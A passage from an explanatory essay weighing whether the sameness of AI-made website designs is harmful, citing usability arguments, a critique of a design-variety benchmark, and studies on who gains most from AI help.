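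Much of the sameness that a variety score measures makes websites easier to use. Jakob Nielsen, a usability researcher, has long argued that people spend most of their time on other sites and so expect a new one to work like those they already know. Someone trying to cancel a clinic appointment benefits if the menu is in its usual place. An original menu has to be much better than the ordinary one to be worth the time every visitor spends learning it.

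This defence justifies similar layouts better than similar styling. Visitors find a menu more easily when it is in a familiar place, but they gain no such help from a familiar shade of cream. A design would often be most useful with a conventional structure and its own colours, type, pictures and words. Design Creativity Bench rewards nearly the opposite because it gives layout heavy weight. A model could improve its score by rearranging a settings page in ways that users would hate.

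Convention also helps people who could not have hired a designer. In several studies, the least skilled people gained the most from AI. In Doshi and Hauser's study, readers enjoyed the least creative writers' stories up to 22.6% more when those writers could ask AI for five ideas, which put them roughly level with the most creative writers. Holzner and colleagues found a clear gain in creativity for laypeople but none for academics or people in business. On the art site that Zhou and Lee studied, favourites were spread more evenly among artists who used AI than among those who didn't.

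For the same reason, a fall in average variety doesn't always mean that something has disappeared. Suppose ten bakeries have ten different websites, and ten more that had no website each get the same cream page from Claude. The chance that two sites picked at random match rises from zero to 24%. But the ten original designs still exist, the number of different designs has risen from ten to eleven, and customers can look up the opening hours of ten more bakeries.

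The case is weaker if the original ten bakeries then drop their designers because the cream page is cheaper. Both things are probably happening, and the balance between them matters more to what is lost than any similarity score. To measure that balance, researchers would have to ask owners of new AI-made sites what they had before and what they would have done without AI. The answers might include a designer, a template, a social media page or a paper sign in the window.
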